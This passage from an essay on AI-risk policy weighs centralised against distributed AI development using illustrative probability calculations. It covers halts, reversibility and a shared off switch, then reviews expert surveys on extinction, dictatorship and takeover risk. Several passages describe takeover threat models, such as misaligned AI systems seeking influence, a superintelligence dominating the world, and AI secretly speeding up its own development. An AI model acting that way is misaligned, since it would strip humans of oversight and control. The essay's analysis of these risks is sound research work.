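Nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose centralising lowers the risk of extinction by x percentage points and raises the risk of dictatorship by y. In the version without escape, centralising is the better choice if d is greater than 1 − x/y. With x at 10 and y at 15, this gives the original threshold of 1/3. If y is 30, the threshold rises to 2/3. If y is only 5, it falls to −1, and centralising is better even if the dictatorship is considerably worse than extinction. One can still do the calculation with averages of the plausible estimates, but those averages would themselves be guesses,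 and small changes in them could reverse the answer.

People also disagree about d. Two officials who accept the same probabilities will choose differently if one puts d at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, and research on AI will not settle their disagreement. An American and a Chinese official might also value a world government very differently, depending on which country ran it. Barnett and Scher avoid that dispute by assuming that whoever wins the race will probably lose control of the result.

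The most important omission is probably that governments have more than two choices. Suppose safeguards halved the risk of dictatorship under centralised AI, from 20% to 10%, and raised the chance of a good future by the same 10 percentage points. Centralising would then have an expected value of 0.85 + 0.10d and would beat distributing for any d above −1. Alternatively, better safety work could cut the risk of extinction under distributed AI from 15% to 8%. Distributing would then beat centralising without the safeguards for any d below 0.8. In either case, most disagreements about d would no longer affect which strategy is better.

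Measures that reduce every risk are hard to find. Protecting models from theft comes close, since it makes misuse harder and would help whether the strategy is a halt, a national project or light regulation. But security that kept out every foreign government would undermine deterrence through threats of sabotage, which works only if rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them.

### Avoiding irreversible outcomes first

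People who would rather not put a number on dictatorship could instead give priority to preventing whatever nobody can undo. Humanity could recover from many wars and most bad governments, but not from extinction. Scher and colleagues reason similarly. They think humanity could probably survive the dangers of AI as a tool, including its use for police-state oppression, but call AI that permanently disempowers people a greater and "more irreversible" risk.

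This reasoning favours waiting. Governments can shorten a long halt if alignment proves easier than they feared, whereas people might never be able to switch off a misaligned superintelligence. In another invented example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If development goes ahead now, the chance of a good future is 90% in the easy case and 30% in the hard case, or 60% on average. During a halt, researchers find out which case they are in. If alignment is hard, they work on it until the chance of a good future reaches 70%, which raises the average to 80%.

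The halt might also turn into a permanent dictatorship. If the probability of this is p and such a dictatorship is worth nothing, the halt is worth 0.80 × (1 − p), which is better than going ahead as long as p is below 25%. If the risk is 1% each year, p passes 25% in the halt's twenty-ninth year. The case for a short halt can therefore be strong even when the case for a very long one is weak.

Reversibility is a less helpful guide when both bad outcomes might be permanent. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that AI could sustain a regime for millions of years, extinction and dictatorship are both irreversible, and people still have to compare how bad they are. A formally reversible measure may also be hard to reverse in practice. Either leading power could refuse to end the halt, and agencies set up to enforce it would have their own reasons to continue it.

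Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people will die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. Doing nothing closes off options too. AI chips spread to more places, governments may build secret facilities, and cheaper training makes a later halt harder to verify. Like maxipok, the rule can also be harsh. A government that always put preventing irreversible outcomes first would accept a war that killed hundreds of millions in return for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

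The principle is most convincing for steps that require little sacrifice and keep choices open, such as the team's request that governments build an off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Countries could agree to this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But whoever controlled the switch might be able to shut down everyone else's AI and keep their own running. Barnett and Scher leave open who should hold it and how to protect it from an illegitimate seizure of power. Scher and colleagues mention one option, also found in Plan A, in which the United States and China each hold a switch for the other's data centres. Neither could then easily use its switch to dominate the other, but this would not protect anyone else if the two governments decided to rule together.

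## How experts divide the risk between outcomes

A government would need separate probabilities for extinction and permanent dictatorship to compare centralised with distributed AI. Researchers have surveyed specialists about AI risk for more than a decade, but have usually asked about extinction and other permanent disasters together. The surveys give a rough idea of how worried specialists are, but much less information about which bad future they expect.

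### Dividing a catastrophe between scenarios

In 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published an early survey that tried to separate the possibilities. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey told respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and asked which of five scenarios, or some other scenario, had happened. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. In one from 2012–2014, which Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes, philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance at about 20%, and technical researchers at about 7%.

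| Scenario | How the survey described it | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value | Not stated |
| Christiano's bang | Many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically | People either die out or permanently lose all influence |
| Christiano's whimper | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure | Presumably, but they permanently lose some influence |
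| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | Not stated |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | Not stated |

None of these categories is specific to dystopia. Respondents who expected a permanent dictatorship could have put it under misuse, under war if a war produced it, or under "other scenarios". The answers therefore give more information about pathways than about outcomes.

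The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15–18% for each of the five and 25% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, so the typical safety researcher thought misaligned AI was about as likely to be responsible as humans and unlisted causes combined.

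Experts can disagree strongly even when the medians for different scenarios are similar. Suppose three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 10%, although each researcher thinks one scenario is far more likely than the others. The real answers were less extreme, but 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

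The respondents themselves had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random. Martin's report on AI misuse cites a survey with the same level of confidence. It is probably the same survey, so his figures should not count as separate evidence.

Some respondents described their "other scenarios" in comments, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up at the time. The published summary does not report how many people had a dystopia in mind, so the 20% may not be an early warning of the dystopias described in later, more detailed work on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, including futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One reader pointed out that the definition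 also seemed to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. Some of the 20% may therefore represent futures with too little AI, or pleasant futures that could have been much better.

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a broader group of people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in both 2016 and 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and included four questions of this kind. The medians were 5% for three of them and 10% for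 the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before coding agents became widespread. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

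The main question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous edition. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 52 of 100 people answer 5% and the other 48 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If three people then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points. In the latest edition, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% across three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%. About a quarter gave at least 25%, which pulls the mean well above the median.

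Many optimists share these worries. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

A more basic problem with using the question to estimate the probability of dystopia is that a world dictatorship might not count. The dictator's subjects would have lost power, but some humans would still rule, so researchers could disagree about whether the human species had been disempowered. Under the benevolent AI ruler that Sparrow objects to, all humans would have lost control, but a respondent who thought they were better off might not call this "severe". Two researchers who expected the same future could therefore give different answers. Even if they agreed on the definition, a 10% answer might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for survival without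 power, or the reverse.

### Concern about control, manipulation and inequality

A separate question in the AI Impacts surveys is closer to the everyday idea of dystopia. Researchers rate how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. The 2023 edition had eleven of these, including that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", as Time's *Katja Grace* quotes it. At least a third of the participants thought that each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio gives these shares for the newest edition:

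| Development | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their people | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
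| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Machine-learning researchers are clearly more likely to worry about authoritarian control than about powerful AI with the wrong goals. This fits Aaronson and Barak's point that AI-Dystopia needs much less advanced technology than an AI takeover does. But this does not mean that these researchers think a permanent dictatorship is more likely than a takeover. A researcher might be almost certain that several governments will use AI to watch their citizens more closely, and give an irreversible takeover a 5% chance. She could reasonably express extreme concern about the first and only some concern about the second, if she thinks the takeover is too unlikely to worry about much. She could also rate both as extreme concerns, since she does not have to rank them.

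The authoritarian item also doesn't specify how long the control must last or how far it must spread. A single country that tightened its surveillance for a decade would fit the description, though Ord would not call that an existential catastrophe. Governments that already use AI in this way might fit it too.

### Why the surveys cannot be combined

Combining results from different surveys does not give reliable probabilities for separate outcomes, because the surveys asked different groups different questions. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and half of it comes from misaligned AI taking control, then the chance of such a takeover is 5%. But the 10% comes from machine-learning researchers in 2024, and the half comes from safety researchers in 2020, who were dividing up a broader kind of catastrophe. Subtraction has a similar problem. A forecasting tournament mentioned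 in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Subtracting that from 10% would leave 7% for severe disempowerment, but the tournament's forecasters might also have given a much lower answer than 10% to the combined question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

People who answer these surveys may also differ from those who don't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers are not very worried about the technology and may never have opened the survey. Such a difference could matter a lot, because the response rate was 15% then and has since fallen to 10%. If only 20% of the people who ignored the latest survey would have given the worst outcomes a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, compared with 51% among respondents.

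That figure is invented, and there is some evidence against a bias this large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. But this comparison covers only characteristics that AI Impacts could check for people who never replied, which did not include their opinions about risk. The error could also go in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks the latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

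Selection can be much stronger in other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the median attendee put the risk between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are not typical, but the paper also lists other possible reasons for the gap from the 2023 result, including the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers and two years of progress in AI. Selection also affects surveys of safety researchers, though less strongly, since many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

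Small changes in wording can greatly change experts' answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events should come at fairly similar times, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Answers to the questions about catastrophe varied less in 2023, and AI Impacts regards this as evidence that the 5% figure is robust. But all four questions mentioned extinction or something similar, so the agreement can't show how people would answer a question about dystopia alone.

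In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about something more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting human-level AI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are or use past accuracy to decide which survey to believe. Experts also have no track record at predicting permanent dictatorships.

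### Surveys that ask about power separately

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how likely specialists think a permanent dystopia is, separately from extinction. Metaculus forecasters gave AI-Dystopia about a 25% chance, but they are not selected for their expertise, and a dystopia of that kind could be temporary.

The closest expert study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from two research groups at MIT. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The study lists power centralisation separately from the loss of human agency and autonomy, which roughly matches the difference between a dictatorship and gradual disempowerment.

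According to IDM, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation among their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, with 26.8%. The experts also estimated how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective countermeasures, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five, including power centralisation, stayed above 10%. The loss of human agency was not among those five, so the panel must have put it between 5% and 10%.

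These numbers are high for such a short period, but the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The last of these could well describe a dystopia, but a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. An expert who expected one badly run monopoly to cause economic losses on that scale could have given power centralisation a high probability without expecting a dictatorship anywhere.

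*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds that specialists worry about power, but it does not report how likely they think the worst case is. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The two most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI might speed up its own development in secret. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for themselves, and Davidson and colleagues list this kind of exclusive access as a risk factor for coups. The interviews help show what experts fear, but 25 people are too few to represent the field.

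*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Over half of the respondents said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable. This doesn't show how likely they thought that outcome was, because an official who accepts almost no risk would give the same answer about a 1% chance, while a more tolerant one might not give it even about 10%.

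Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's format would suit the missing question quite well if the options were outcomes instead of pathways. Respondents could first give the chance of a permanent catastrophe, then divide it between extinction, collapse, rule by AI over surviving humans, and rule by a few humans over everyone else. They would also need a separate option for comfortable worlds that fall short of what was possible, because otherwise a high number could mean either a police state or a missed opportunity.
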